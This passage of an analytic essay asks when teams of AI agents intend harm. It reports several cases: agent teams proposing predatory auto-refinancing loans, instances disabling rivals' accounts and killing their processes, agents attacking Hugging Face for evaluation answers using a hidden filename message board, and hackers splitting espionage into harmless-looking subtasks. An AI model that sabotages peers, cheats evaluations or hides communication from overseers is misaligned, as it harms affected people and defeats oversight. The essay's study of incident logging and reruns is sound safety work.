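The philosopher Manuel Velasquez objected to this way of thinking about companies. According to Fourie, he held that a company's actions always originate in its members, and that people can only speak *as if* the company had intentions of its own. If so, an organisation can do useful damage without anyone having used that damage as a means. The unplanned version of the deletion would be an example, because no instance had the job of making room.

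Peter French had argued that a company's chain of command and decision rules turn its members' separate acts into a corporate decision. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, make a similar reply precise with a common design in reinforcement learning. A component called the actor chooses an action *a*, and a critic predicts the reward, y = q(a). The actual reward is r. The two components have different objectives:

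- The actor makes the predicted reward y as high as possible.
- The critic makes its error, ℓ(y, r), as low as possible.

Neither component maximises r, but together they behave as a single agent that does. Jørgensen and colleagues in effect apply Dennett's intentional stance to groups, and call a group a collective agent if the stance predicts its joint actions. They also require the agent to behave differently in at least some circumstances, to exclude goals that any behaviour would satisfy equally well.

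The reply works for the actor and critic because changing the rewards changes the predictions, which changes the actions. It fails for the unplanned deletion because the deleting instance has no information about whether anyone needs space. Velasquez's objection is correct in that case, and nobody used the loss as a means. The engineer who let an agent delete from any list in a shared folder may still have been careless.

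If the company later tried many arrangements of agents and kept those that finished the most migrations, it might keep this one because deleting large files makes room. The loss of those files would then be a means for the selection process but not for the arrangement it selected, as with the video recommender.

### Evidence from teams of agents

Large teams of agents can now pursue a long plan through shared records. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, Anthropic, 2026) describes one lead agent and 999 helpers that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They proved a list of 60 statements, 59 of them milestones on the way to the theorem, and used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work.

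In Anthropic's earlier proof of the same theorem, the first attempts failed because agents lost track of the project. The problem went away when they moved to a platform with a shared graph that connected each statement to the smaller statements it depended on. That graph is a written record of means and ends. The improvement suggests that the team relied on this record to pursue the theorem, though the platform also changed how the agents divided their work.

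In the 1,000-agent run, the scaffold sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going. These messages also make the team's persistence harder to interpret as evidence of a purpose.

The most relevant experiments on harm are in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, by Shen, Zhu and colleagues, which tested simulated consultancies and software teams. Across 12 tasks, teams scored higher than single agents on the business goal and lower on ethics. In one task, a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. A single instance of Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers, calling this predatory, and scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. A team of Opus 4.1 instances proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically, and scored 0.8 for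 business and 0.35 for ethics.

The borrowers' extra payments are the source of the profit, so in that plan the harm is a means. Whether harm is a means is less clear in the software tasks. In one, a team had to build a news recommender that attracted views without spreading misinformation. The teams split such work into parts, and no agent kept track of the ethical goal for the whole system. Misinformation might then spread because it attracts views, without any agent choosing it for that reason. It would still be a means in the recommender's code, in the sense that the code would stop promoting false stories if people stopped clicking on them.

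Changing agents' instructions can change the harm they cause. Shen and colleagues varied the size and structure of the teams, and the only organisational feature that mattered was the share of agents with adversarial prompts. The choice of model also mattered, and the gap in ethics was much smaller with Opus 4.5. These results do not show whether a particular harm depended on what it would achieve.

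Anthropic's experiments with conflicting instructions come closer to that. Three instances of the same model each had to convert a program to a different language, without knowing about the others. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes. Mythos Preview considered removing its rivals' access and wrote, "That would stop them from deploying." Each agent used sabotage as a means to its own goal, but the sabotage served no goal that the three shared. The outcome varied by model, and 98% of Mythos 5's runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the others. Giving all three agents the same target language would show how much of the sabotage came from the conflicting instructions.

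It is no easier to tell what a team of agents knows than what its purposes are. Anthropic also had groups of four agents choose between two options, with the decisive facts split among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, but groups of Mythos 5 instances did so about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17–36%. One subagent may note that a folder holds the only backups without the team foreseeing their loss, which makes oblique intent harder to establish.

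In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes a real incident in which a group of hackers had Claude break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks for other Claude instances. The intrusions were the hackers' means of espionage, whatever purpose the subagents attributed to their tasks. Checking each command or agent separately can miss the hackers' purpose.

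Another of Anderson's cases contains an accidental test of memory. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to their own cybersecurity evaluations. They used filenames in a compromised system as a hidden message board, where they shared ways of breaking in. Some wrote that they should continue because their peers were doing so. OpenAI unknowingly cleared the board, and the agents eventually rebuilt it.

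Each agent could therefore get the aim from its own task as well as from the board, which also supplied methods and encouragement. Anderson notes that the swarm may have made each agent worse, or may itself count as an agent that was less aligned than its members. We can't tell from the incident whether either is true, because the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

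### Records and reruns

There is little direct evidence about memory. The message board was cleared by accident, with no comparison group, and the experiments on teams mostly varied models, roles and prompts. In replays of Mythos 5's attack on a software maintainer, correcting the summary it resumed from had little effect without an explicit order to stop, but those replays involved one agent continuing its own work. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) distinguishes integrated teams from loose collections of agents, and concludes that more work is needed to establish when such integration arises.

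Someone investigating a divided deletion would need much more than the final command. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend keeping the inputs and outputs of every model and scaffold component, the models' reasoning, a log of changes to the software, and the state of each tool before, during and after its use. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) adds that combining several agents' logs can show how a malfunction spreads between them. The investigator would also need memory records, including every version of the task list and notes, which instance read each version, and the full history behind each summary.

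With those records, an investigator could restore the team to the moment before the orchestrator gave its order, remove "Make room for the migration" from the task list but leave the steps, and run the team again to see whether the written purpose mattered. If the team still deleted the backups, the investigator could repeat the run with the bigger disk added. If the team then left the backups alone, it would have kept the purpose somewhere else, perhaps in the orchestrator's prompt, or worked it out again from the error message.

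Such reruns are possible only while the records exist. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues noted that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers have nothing stored.
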